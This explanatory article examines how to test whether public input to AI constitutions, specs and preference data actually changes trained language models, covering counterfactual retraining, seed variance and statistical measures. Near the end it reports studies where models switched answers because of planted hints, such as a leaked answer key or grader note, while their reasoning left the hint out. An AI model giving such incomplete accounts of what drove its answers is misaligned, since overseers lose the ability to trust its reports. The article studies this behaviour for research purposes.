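# Testing whether collective input changes a trained AI system's behavior

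## What does it mean for public input to change a model?

Public input to AI means asking members of the public how an AI model should behave and using their answers to shape it. The models concerned are large language models, which write text in reply to text and are used in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most leading developers have tried the practice in some form; *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among them. Participants may vote on proposed rules, rank sample answers, write comments or debate a question in a group. Collective input is the general term for the opinions, votes, proposals or judgments that an organizer gathers from many people to shape how a model behaves.

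After collecting public input, a developer can usually show how many people took part and what they asked for. It is much harder to show that the model would have turned out differently if they had asked for something else. Public input has to go through the ordinary training process to affect the model, so this section describes that process first.

### How developers shape a model's behavior

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a language model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The resulting model is fluent, but nothing in the procedure favors a helpful continuation over a rude or dangerous one.

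Developers deal with that afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard sequence in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on good examples, each an instruction followed by a response worth imitating.
2. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. From the rankings, developers train a separate reward model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer and so works as an automatic scorer.
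3. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward whatever scores well, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to where it began.

In practice, an AI judge can replace the human rankers, which is cheaper at scale but may carry the judge's biases into the new model. Developers also usually repeat the sequence, revising the rankings, safety policies and reward models as they go, so a public consultation always coincides with other changes. If the next model behaves differently, the consultation is only one of many possible reasons.

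### Three ways in

The public can influence this process through a constitution, a written list of principles used in training to decide which of a model's answers is better. In the original form of the technique, which Anthropic named Constitutional AI, an AI judge is given a principle and picks which of two answers fits it better. These choices replace the human rankings used in the standard sequence. If members of the public write the principles, or vote on them, their views bear on every comparison the judge makes.

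Anthropic has partly moved away from a list. In January 2026 it published a long explanatory constitution for Claude, and it now has Claude use that constitution to produce several kinds of training material: texts that teach it, conversations where it might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic staff wrote the constitution with feedback from outside experts. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls documents that encode a model's values the highest-leverage point in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. That is a fair reason for the public to want a say in what these documents contain.

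OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. It differs from a constitution in the narrow sense because OpenAI wrote it mainly for human readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behavior the company wants and leaves open how training is to produce it. Public feedback is one of four recurring sources of changes that the company lists, along with problems its staff notice, shifts in policy, and new products. For an outside suggestion to affect a chatbot, staff therefore have to change the text and then get the model to follow it. The text keeps changing, though not always by much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared a new version with the old one in November 2026 and found the two philosophically and practically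 similar.

The remaining route is to skip the document and train directly on preference data, which are records of which of several model answers people preferred. If the people ranking the answers tend to favor cautious ones, the reward model will learn to score caution highly, even though nobody wrote down "be cautious". This is the most direct of the three routes but also the hardest to inspect, because readers can't dispute a reward model's parameters as they can a sentence in a constitution. Preference data can also help developers write a document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people and used their rankings of sample answers to draft changes to the Model Spec.

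The public could also have a say at other stages of development. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) finds room for collective decisions on whether to build a system, which data to collect, what objective to train for, and when the system is fit to release. Those decisions would give the public more power than a say over how a chatbot answers. Public input affects the answers most directly through constitutions, the Model Spec and preference data.

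### From an opinion to a behavior

When public input reaches a model through a rule document, the process has five stages: people's opinions, a summary of them, the document, training, and the behavior of the model that users interact with. A person or program makes choices at every step from one stage to the next.

Organizers first summarize the public's input, because a thousand people will express different views. They merge similar statements, drop those that seem off topic, and decide how much support a view needs to be kept. They then rewrite the remaining statements as rules for the model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from a sample of Americans. They rewrote "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording is about as faithful as it can be, but it still turns a general standard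 into a comparison between two responses, both of which might be rude.

Training adds another layer of interpretation to public input. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, argued in a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School that the word "ethical" in the constitution means, in some sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean while generating training data. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. By that stage, the organizers, the drafters and the model have each interpreted what the public intended.

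The trained model may still depart from the document. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach a conflicting habit. It cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may give wrong ones in new settings. The behavior a user sees also depends on things outside the model, such as saved memories, custom instructions and monitoring.

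*SIGMA* (2026) offers some evidence on how much a document's content affects a trained model. Researchers varied the spec that a model used to generate the responses for its own further training. A version containing only safety material reduced misaligned behavior the most, but it also lowered the model's score for harmless tasks on AgentHarm, a test of how models act on harmful and harmless tasks, from 76.6 before training to 66.8. A version with only the section titles reduced misalignment less than the full text, so the explanations of the rules seem to matter too. Yet a version built around rules and a version built around values performed roughly alike. Documents that read quite differently can therefore produce models that score about the same on a given set of tests, so a changed document doesn't prove that the model has changed. None of these specs came from a public consultation,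 so the experiment bears only on how a document changes a model, not on how public input changes the document.

People outside the company can check very little of this. They can read the constitution and talk to the model, but as Carlsmith pointed out, much of the training process, including the data and some of the techniques, is not public.

### Responsiveness and its look-alikes

Public input changes a model if the model would have behaved differently had people said something else. The whole process, from input to behavior, is responsive if the behavior would have changed in the direction that matches the change in input.

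Bachmann and colleagues supply a notation that makes this easier to pin down. They treat an AI system as a function *f* that takes a prompt *X* and the stated preferences of *n* people, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, and returns an output *Y*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

If *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *f*(*X*), the system ignores the preferences. Such a system can still look fair because, by ignoring everyone, it satisfies anonymity. This is a standard requirement in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, that every voter count the same.

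Responsiveness requires that two different sets of preferences, *P* and *P*′, put through the same process, produce models that differ in the way that *P* and *P*′ do. A difference between *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) and *f*(*X*) is not quite enough to show this. A developer might react to every consultation by making the model a little more cautious, in which case holding the consultation changed the model but what people said in it had no effect. Models also vary by chance, so a test has to compare many answers from repeated training runs.

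A developer can easily appear responsive to public input without changing how its model behaves. In an invented example, a developer's chatbot gives answers of about 60 words, and when the developer consults the public, most people ask for short answers. The developer publishes a report quoting participants, adds "Keep answers brief" to the constitution, and trains a new model, but the new model's answers are still about 60 words long.

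The public asked for short answers and has them. This is agreement, which means that the outcome matches the input, whether or not the input caused it. The published report is acknowledgement, which means that someone cites, quotes or summarizes the input, whether or not anything changed. The new line in the constitution is uptake, which means that an idea from the input appears in the resulting document or policy. The developer can truthfully claim all three. Whether the process was responsive depends on how long the model's answers would have been if people had asked for long ones, and nobody has trained that version. If its answers would still have run to 60 words, the consultation made no difference to length, but if they would have run to 180, the process was responsive even though users saw no change.

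For the same reason, comparing the model before and after a consultation can mislead. In the example, the comparison would show no effect even if the process were fully responsive. It could also show a large effect where there was none, for instance if the developer had already decided to shorten answers to save on computing costs and happened to consult the public that month. Responsiveness is also a matter of degree. If a request for long answers would have moved the average from 60 words to 70, the public had a little influence. The public can also change the model without getting what it wanted, as when it asks for 20-word answers and the average falls only to 40.

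Published work on real models mixes these ideas, and the field has no settled vocabulary for them. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as a state in which "the LM's actual behavior is consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior", which is agreement in the terms above. The headline figure from OpenAI's survey also measures agreement. Participants' rankings matched those of a model applying the existing Spec about 80% of the time. This shows that the Spec was already close to what these participants wanted, but it can't show that they had any effect on the Spec, which was written before the survey.

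Acknowledgement is the easiest of the four to produce and the least informative. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, Anthropic described talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hoped that the talks "might inform" things like the content of Claude's constitution. This is candid, but it leaves open whether the talks had any effect. The same account also describes something closer to uptake. A discussion of how a mentor can act as an external conscience led staff to try giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Versions with the tool built into Claude's decision process misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the company had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing.

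Uptake of a public idea into a document is better evidence of influence than a quotation in a report, but the idea may already have been there, or the drafters may have thought of it anyway. It may also never be used in training. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic used one clause from its public constitution to train a deployed Claude model. To learn whether Claude acts differently because of that clause, someone would have to train a comparable model without it.

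### Why the cause might matter, and why it might not

People who base a developer's legitimacy on a fair process care mostly about whether public input caused the change in the model. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose argument Huang and colleagues take up, holds that the task is to find principles widely held to be fair rather than the one true morality, and that people who dislike a principle may still accept it if nobody had an arbitrary advantage in choosing it. That defense fails if their choice had no effect. Ovadya and colleagues grade processes by how much power they transfer. At the lowest level with any public involvement, the public's conclusions only inform the company, which may interpret them as it likes. Without a binding promise, evidence of responsiveness is almost the only sign that the input counted. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues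 of AI alignment*, Huq, a law professor, complains that AI companies use words like "constitution", which suggest an accountable institution, in settings that lack the mechanisms for accountability, and then benefit from the confusion, though he allows that the companies may be sincere.

Someone who cares mainly about results can reply that good behavior is good whatever its cause. A patient who gets honest and accurate advice from a chatbot benefits equally whether a survey or an employee produced the rule about honesty. The public can also ask for bad things. OpenAI set aside some of the changes its participants favored, on grounds of principle or feasibility, and anyone who thinks it chose well will count that as a merit of the process. The disagreement has few practical consequences while the developer and the public want the same thing. It matters more when public opinion shifts, because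 a model that matched the old opinion by luck can't be expected to match the new one.

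## How is a test that varies the input carried out?

The direct way to learn whether public input changed a model is to retrain the model on different input, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results. This is called a counterfactual test. Anthropic did roughly this when it compared a model trained on a publicly written constitution with one trained on the company's own, but nobody has published the full procedure for a deployed model. Researchers who study training data, privacy and model auditing already use the individual steps.

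The tester first needs a question whose answer is a number. Suppose a developer asks the public whether its chatbot should give its own view on contested questions, such as whether to lower the voting age, or only lay out the arguments. The score is the percentage of a fixed set of contested questions on which the model gives its own view. The tester writes down in advance which way each change in the input should move the score, because anyone who looks at enough behaviors afterwards will find one that changed.

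### Writing the input variants

The tester then prepares several versions of the input. Each version and the models trained on it form one arm of the test.

Reversing the input changes it the most. If 30% of participants wanted the chatbot to give views and 70% did not, the reversed arm swaps the two figures but keeps the number of participants and the length of their comments the same. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used a similar design on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained each model on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as someone with one of six beliefs about themselves would write them. Three beliefs were negative, such as being incapable, and three were their positive opposites. The six training sets used the same events and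 prompts and differed only in the replies. After training, the models chose replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question left out of the training.

The same experiment shows why a test should compare two trained arms rather than a new model with an old one. Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies. That alone raised choices of the belief "worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points, and training on replies written from that belief added only 5.0 to 16.7 more. Someone who compared the "worthy" models with the untrained ones would have attributed the change to the content of the replies, although it came largely from training itself.

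The effects of opposite inputs can differ in size. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a small example with a 124-million-parameter model and training text that amplified, weakened or reversed a grammatical pattern. Over five runs per arm, the model's average preference score rose by 0.73 in the amplified arm, fell by 0.43 in the weakened arm and fell by 0.29 in the reversed arm, compared with a rise of 0.03 in the control arm. Every run went in the predicted direction, but the reversed text had less than half the effect of the amplified text.

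To test whether one group's participation made a difference, the tester can delete that group's contributions, such as everything from participants under 30. A finding of no change is ambiguous, because older participants may have asked for the same things. Deletion also shrinks the input, so the tester needs to compare the result with that of deleting the same number of contributions at random. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used random comparison sets of this kind in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where they deleted and altered training examples.

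Graded strength means changing the balance of opinion in steps. The closest real experiment is by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. From these they built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models leaned toward the larger group by more than its share of the data. On questions that training had not covered, the models' answers followed the mix mainly between 30% and 70% and then leveled off. A tester who compared only the 70% and 100% sets could have wrongly concluded from the uncovered questions that the mix had no effect.

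A distinctive harmless request asks for something the model would be unlikely to do by chance. For example, participants might ask that the chatbot name the hoopoe whenever it needs an example of a bird. Very few models do this already, so even a small effect is noticeable. But a developer has no reason to refuse this request, so its success doesn't show that a costly or controversial request would also change the model's behavior.

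The last variant is a placebo variation, which changes the input but not its meaning, for example by paraphrasing or reordering comments. It should not change behavior. If rewording the input moves the score as far as reversing it does, the tester can't attribute the effect of the reversal to what people wanted. Length also needs to be controlled. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare list of rules with one version that added reasons and another that added detailed subrules. The two longer versions were matched in length, and all three had the same amount of training data, so the amount of text could not explain a difference between the longer versions.

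### Freezing everything else

Once the variants are ready, the tester keeps the starting model, the code, the training settings and every prompt the same across runs. This takes work because a constitution can enter training at several points. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which examines how later training can undo a trained character, Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings, and the new model trains on them. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes questions to which a rule applies. A third model answers them with the constitution in its instructions, and a filter keeps only the answers and reasoning that are consistent with the constitution. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge checks the new model's answers against the constitution and supplies the reward.

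A changed constitution has to go through all of these steps. If the tester gives the judge the new text but reuses the old documents and answers, most of the training material still reflects the old input. The tester should generate new documents and answers by the same procedure, with the same versions of the writing models, the same instructions to them and the same number of documents.

The filter may reject more answers under one constitution than under another, which would leave the arms with unequal amounts of data. The tester can add data to the smaller arm to isolate the effect of the rules' content, or leave the gap and treat it as part of the input's practical effect. Either choice is defensible if the tester makes it before seeing the results.

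Human staff are harder to hold constant than code, because people who summarized the real comments will remember them when they summarize the reversed ones. Separate teams with identical written instructions, none of them told which input is real, come closest to a fair comparison. Each arm needs several teams so that one unusual team doesn't decide the outcome. A tester can avoid these problems by starting from finished constitutions, but then learns nothing about the steps that turn public input into a constitution.

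### Why one model per arm is not enough

Two models trained on the same data with the same code will usually differ. Training shuffles the examples and often sets some parameters to random starting values, and a number called the random seed controls both. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models that the training data shape. Comparing one model from each arm therefore mixes the effect of the input with run-to-run variation, the difference between models trained on the same input with different seeds.

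This variation can be larger than the effects researchers hope to find. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Greek, identical except for the seed. Their accuracies differed by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study. But all three always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The tester therefore has to measure the variation for the behavior being tested, because it may be very different for another behavior.

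Behaviors closer to the usual subjects of public consultations also vary with the random seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three seeds. Their agreement score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model sides with the first group whenever it sides with either. The standard deviation of this score between runs ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the combination of model and training method.

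*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for comparing single runs. It counts a difference as larger than run-to-run variation only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in their seed. This is about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single run (twice the square root of two). By this rule, two single runs in the study by Liu and colleagues would have to differ by about 0.03 in the steadiest case and 0.21 in the least steady. In the least steady case, a change of seed alone could easily produce scores of 0.5 and 0.7.

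More test questions don't solve the problem. A thousand answers from each of two models show precisely how those two models differ, but the test still has only one model per arm. This is easy to overlook because good statistical tests exist for comparing answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes one that samples many answers before and after a change. It measures how similar the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones, then shuffles the answers to see how often chance would produce as large a gap between the two measurements. The method works well for a change to a prompt, but if it is applied to two separately trained models, it may correctly detect a difference that came entirely from the seed.

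### Scoring the answers

The tester scores every model on held-out prompts, which are questions that were not used in training and that the people who trained the model have not seen. Some should be close to what the public discussed and others further away. For example, Li and colleagues trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a taste for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. Both models then had identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese. Questions about cheese would have been a poor way to tell them apart, but in other areas the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

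The person or model scoring the answers should not know which arm of the test they came from. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this kind of blind scoring to compare two models. One language model reads some of the pair's answers and proposes a description of how they differ. Another rates how well each of a fresh set of answers fits the description, without being told which of the pair wrote it. They also correct for the number of descriptions they try, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. To check the method, they gave one of two identical models a persona through its prompt. The method recovered the persona in every run, even from questions on unrelated topics.

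In a test of public input, such a search could find side effects that nobody asked for. For example, a model trained to give its views might also become ruder or more long-winded. But a difference between two models is only tentative evidence that the input had an effect until it recurs across several runs of each arm.

### Comparing the arms

In the invented example, the developer trains five models on each of three inputs. In arm A, 30% of participants want the chatbot to give its view. Arm B reverses the input, so 70% want this. The placebo arm uses arm A's input, reworded.

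| Arm | Contested questions on which each run gives a view (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A (30% in favor) | 31, 34, 29, 33, 33 | 32 |
| B (70% in favor) | 41, 44, 40, 43, 42 | 42 |
| Placebo (A reworded) | 30, 35, 32, 34, 34 | 33 |

A tester who had trained only one model per arm might have found a gap between A and B as small as 6 points (34 against 40) or as large as 15 (29 against 44).

The first measure, *R*, is the mean distance between runs on different inputs minus the mean distance between runs on the same input. With one score per run, the distance is the absolute difference between two scores:

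*R* = mean |*a* − *b*| − ½ (mean |*a* − *a*′| + mean |*b* − *b*′|)

Here *a* and *a*′ are two different runs from arm A, and *b* and *b*′ are two different runs from arm B. The 25 pairs with one run from A and one from B differ by 10 points on average. Pairs within A differ by 2.4 and pairs within B by 2.0, which average to 2.2. So *R* is 10 − 2.2 = 7.8 points. For A and the placebo arm, the same calculation gives 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, about what one would expect if the rewording had no effect.

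*R* is half of a standard statistic called energy distance. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) uses a version of energy distance to test whether the responses of a group of AI agents have changed over time. *R* can detect changes that don't affect the average. If the reversed input made some runs outspoken and others silent, the mean might stay at 32% while *R* rose. Similarly, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in a toy problem that removing one training example changed the average prediction only modestly but made retrained models' predictions much more scattered.

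To judge whether chance could produce an *R* of 7.8, the tester assumes that the input made no difference. The labels A and B would then be arbitrary, and any division of the ten scores into two groups of five would be as likely as any other. Only 2 of the 252 possible divisions give an *R* this large, the actual one and the same one with the labels swapped, so *p* is 2/252, or about 0.008.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum number of runs. With three runs per arm there are 20 possible divisions, so a perfect separation gives a *p* of 2/20, or 0.10. Predicting the direction in advance and counting only one of the two extreme divisions lowers this to exactly 0.05, which is still not below the 0.05 threshold. With four runs per arm there are 70 divisions, so a perfect separation gives a *p* of 2/70, or about 0.03, without predicting the direction.

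Luo and colleagues kept the training examples in the same order in every run, so that reshuffling could not explain a difference. This removes noise, but the result holds for only one order. A tester could instead use five seeds, train one model per arm with each, and compare models that share a seed. Valid shuffles then swap labels only within a pair, which leaves 32 arrangements and a smallest possible *p* of 2/32, or about 0.06. This design needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

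The second measure, the slope, is the change in behavior divided by the change in the input. Its sign shows which way the behavior moved, and a negative slope would mean that the model moved away from what people wanted. *R* and its *p* value don't show this, since *R* would be just as large if the public had asked for more views and got fewer. Support rose by 40 points, from 30% to 70%, and the score (the share of questions on which the chatbot gave a view) rose by 10, so the slope is 10/40, or 0.25. Each extra point of public support raised the score by a quarter of a point. Given the spread between runs, a 95% confidence interval for the slope is roughly 0.18 to 0.32.

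Support for a policy and the frequency of a behavior are different quantities that need not change point for point, so a slope of 0.25 should not be read as a quarter of full responsiveness. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the two scales match because both concern the share of answers that side with one group. For one Llama model, raising the Democratic share of the data from 40% to 60% in supervised fine-tuning raised agreement with Democrats from 0.26 to 0.72, a slope of 2.3. Another version of the model first had balanced supervised and preference training, and then a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO in which the mix varied. Raising the Democratic share from 30% to 80% in that stage raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.74, a slope of about 1.0. The slope depends heavily on the training method, so a slope measured under one method is of little use for predicting the slope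 under another.

### When the comparison arm already contains the input

The test assumes that one arm lacks the input that the other has, which may be false if someone has published the input. Pretraining text comes largely from the internet, so the pretrained model from which every arm starts may already have been trained on the constitution, the report on the consultation and news stories about both. This shared exposure, called contamination, usually shrinks the difference between the arms, so a responsive process can look unresponsive.

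Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Pretraining* that text about AI can change a model's behavior. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only this text. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action on 45% of one set of test questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with the added documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

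Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The full constitution, more than 35,000 tokens long, is now public under a license that lets anyone copy it. Its text may well end up in the pretraining data of later models, including any that a tester intends to keep free of it.

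Input can also spread through data that other models write. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer mathematics, general-knowledge and common-sense questions, then trained smaller models on those answers alone. Although the training data contained no opinion questions, the smaller models picked up a trace of the leanings. Their average gap was between 1.5 and 5.6 percentage points, compared with 62.8 for the models that wrote the answers. A tester who has Claude write the training documents may therefore be adding a little of Claude's own constitution to every arm of the test.

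The simplest precaution is to start from a model whose pretraining ended before the consultation, and to score it on the held-out prompts before any further training. Filtering the pretraining data is cruder, since Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.30% of the data, and removing that much can change a model in other ways. Input that nobody has published, such as a reversed version or a newly invented harmless request, is a better safeguard because the arms still differ even if the original input is widespread in the pretraining data. Experiments on legislators face a similar problem when those who receive opinion data pass it on to colleagues in the comparison group.

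### Can cheaper tests replace retraining?

The obvious objection is that repeated pretraining takes too much computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so ten runs would take 200,000. Those models are very small by commercial standards, and no developer will pretrain its largest model ten times to evaluate a consultation.

The test rarely needs to repeat all of pretraining for each arm. Constitutions and preference data mostly enter after pretraining, so every arm can start from the same pretrained model. Even with documents about AI behavior, Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 10% of the base model's training. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes this kind of late training on Gemini 3 Flash, so it isn't limited to small research models. Repeating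 the late training is still expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models costs so much.

Running the whole test on a smaller model saves computing. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of different sizes on ten datasets. The effects of changing the data on a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those on a 760-million-parameter model, with 175 times less computing. At 370 times less, the match became poor on two of six tests. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well models predict text, and a model's willingness to give political views may not scale in the same way. Wu and colleagues found a shift toward the trained belief at every size from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, but it was 14.4 points in the smallest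 model and 23.9 in the largest. Small models may also be noisier. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds diverge partway through training and that only the larger ones converge again. A small model therefore gives better evidence of whether there is an effect, and in which direction, than of how large the effect is.

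A much cheaper option is to put the constitution in the model's prompt and swap one version for another. This takes minutes and needs no training, but it tests how well the model follows instructions, which may differ from what it would learn in training. Wu and colleagues compared prompting with training directly. When a description of the belief was in the prompt, the model's preference for matching replies nearly vanished once they controlled for similarity of wording (the coefficient fell from 0.28 to 0.02). After training, the belief still had an effect under the same control in nine of ten models. Swapping prompts therefore can't replace training, but it can help weed out variants, since two constitutions that produce the same answers when used as prompts are less promising candidates for expensive training.

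Training-data attribution tries to avoid retraining altogether by estimating what each training example contributed. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how a measure of behavior *f* would change if an example *z* counted slightly more in training:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

In this formula, *θ* is the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, *θ*) is its error on the example. Each gradient (∇) gives the direction in which small parameter changes raise *f* or *L* fastest, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters. The last two factors, with the minus sign, give the predicted change in the parameters, and the first factor converts it into a predicted change in behavior.

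The prediction from influence scores holds for tiny changes around one trained model, but a consultation makes a larger change. Luo and colleagues checked the prediction by retraining four open-weight models and measuring whether they declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the 2.5% of training examples with the highest or lowest influence, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, some of them opposite to the predicted direction. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't produce a steady dose-response either. Rewriting the replies in the same examples, however, changed behavior strongly in both directions, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen ones. The influence scores identified examples where changing the content matters, but they didn't predict the effect of deleting those examples, which is what a tester needs to know about a group's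 contributions.

Data attribution works better for narrow facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing the ten most influential examples for each item and retraining made the models repeat the errors less often. A general habit of giving or withholding opinions probably depends on many more examples than a single fact. Public input is also harder to trace because one comment may become a rule, and that rule may become thousands of synthetic documents. An influence score can point to a document, but someone still has to connect that document to the comment.

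Attribution also depends partly on retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact counterfactuals require it, and researchers usually justify their estimates by showing that they agree with retrained models. Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want, so a tester should name the method before seeing any scores.

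Privacy researchers can get many comparisons out of one training run. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), an auditor takes a set of distinctive test items, flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, and trains a single model. The auditor then guesses from the model which items went in. A tester could do the same with harmless requests. If there were 40 requests and they had no influence, about half the guesses would be right, and the chance of 28 or more being right would be less than 1 in 100. However, the requests can interfere with one another, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that one-run audits remain weaker than audits with many runs. The test would also show only whether requests of this kind influence the model on average, not whether the public's majority view on a contested question does.

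Outsiders can usually only compare the versions released before and after a consultation. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test for whether a new version's behavior has changed by more than a chosen tolerance, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The test can show that behavior changed, but not that the consultation caused the change. Comparing behaviors the public asked about with similar ones it didn't mention helps a little. If the chatbot gives its views more often but is no more willing to give medical or legal advice, the change is less likely to come from a general loosening of its caution.

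## How can acting on the input be told apart from citing it?

A developer that consults the public usually publishes something about it afterwards, such as a report quoting participants or a note that they asked for a particular rule. Its chatbot may also mention the consultation when a user asks it to explain an answer. These acknowledgements don't show whether the input changed the model's behavior, because a developer can credit people who had no influence or leave out people who had a lot.

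The answers to the two questions combine into four cases. In the invented examples below, most participants have told a developer that its chatbot should not volunteer its own views on contested political issues.

| | Behavior depends on the input | Behavior does not depend on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Input cited | The developer credits participants for a new rule against volunteering views. Models trained on the reversed input give their views more often. | The developer credits participants for the same rule. Models trained on the reversed input give their views just as rarely. |
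| Input not cited | Participants' rankings of sample answers go into the reward model. The chatbot becomes more reserved, and no document mentions the participants. | Staff set the comments aside as off topic and train the next model as they would have anyway. |

The tester finds a consultation's row by looking for mentions of the input in the developer's documents and the model's explanations. Finding its column requires the counterfactual test, which reading can't replace. If the developer wanted a reserved chatbot from the start, a consultation that worked and one that did nothing can leave behind the same report, constitution and chatbot.

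Researchers have most closely studied the difference between citing an input and acting on it in single answers from language models. The input in these experiments is a hint or a document in the prompt, so researchers can change it and run the model again without retraining. None of the experiments involved a public consultation, but they show how often the input a model cites differs from the input that affected its answer when someone can check both.

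### Planting a cue

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning were a full account of what shaped the answer, people could read it to learn whether an input mattered. The cue test checks whether the account is complete. A researcher asks a question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

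Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* did this with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later repeated the design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a long explanation was not a sign of a complete one.

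Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included a claim that the model had already chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, a note about what the automated grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The hints given as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). In the other 3,115, the reasoning did not credit the hint that changed the answer. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and the number of parameters explained little of the difference.

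How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. Young reads this as a contrast between rule-breaking and social pressure. Public opinion is more like a professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so models may tend not to acknowledge it either, though nobody tested a hint like "most people surveyed prefer C".

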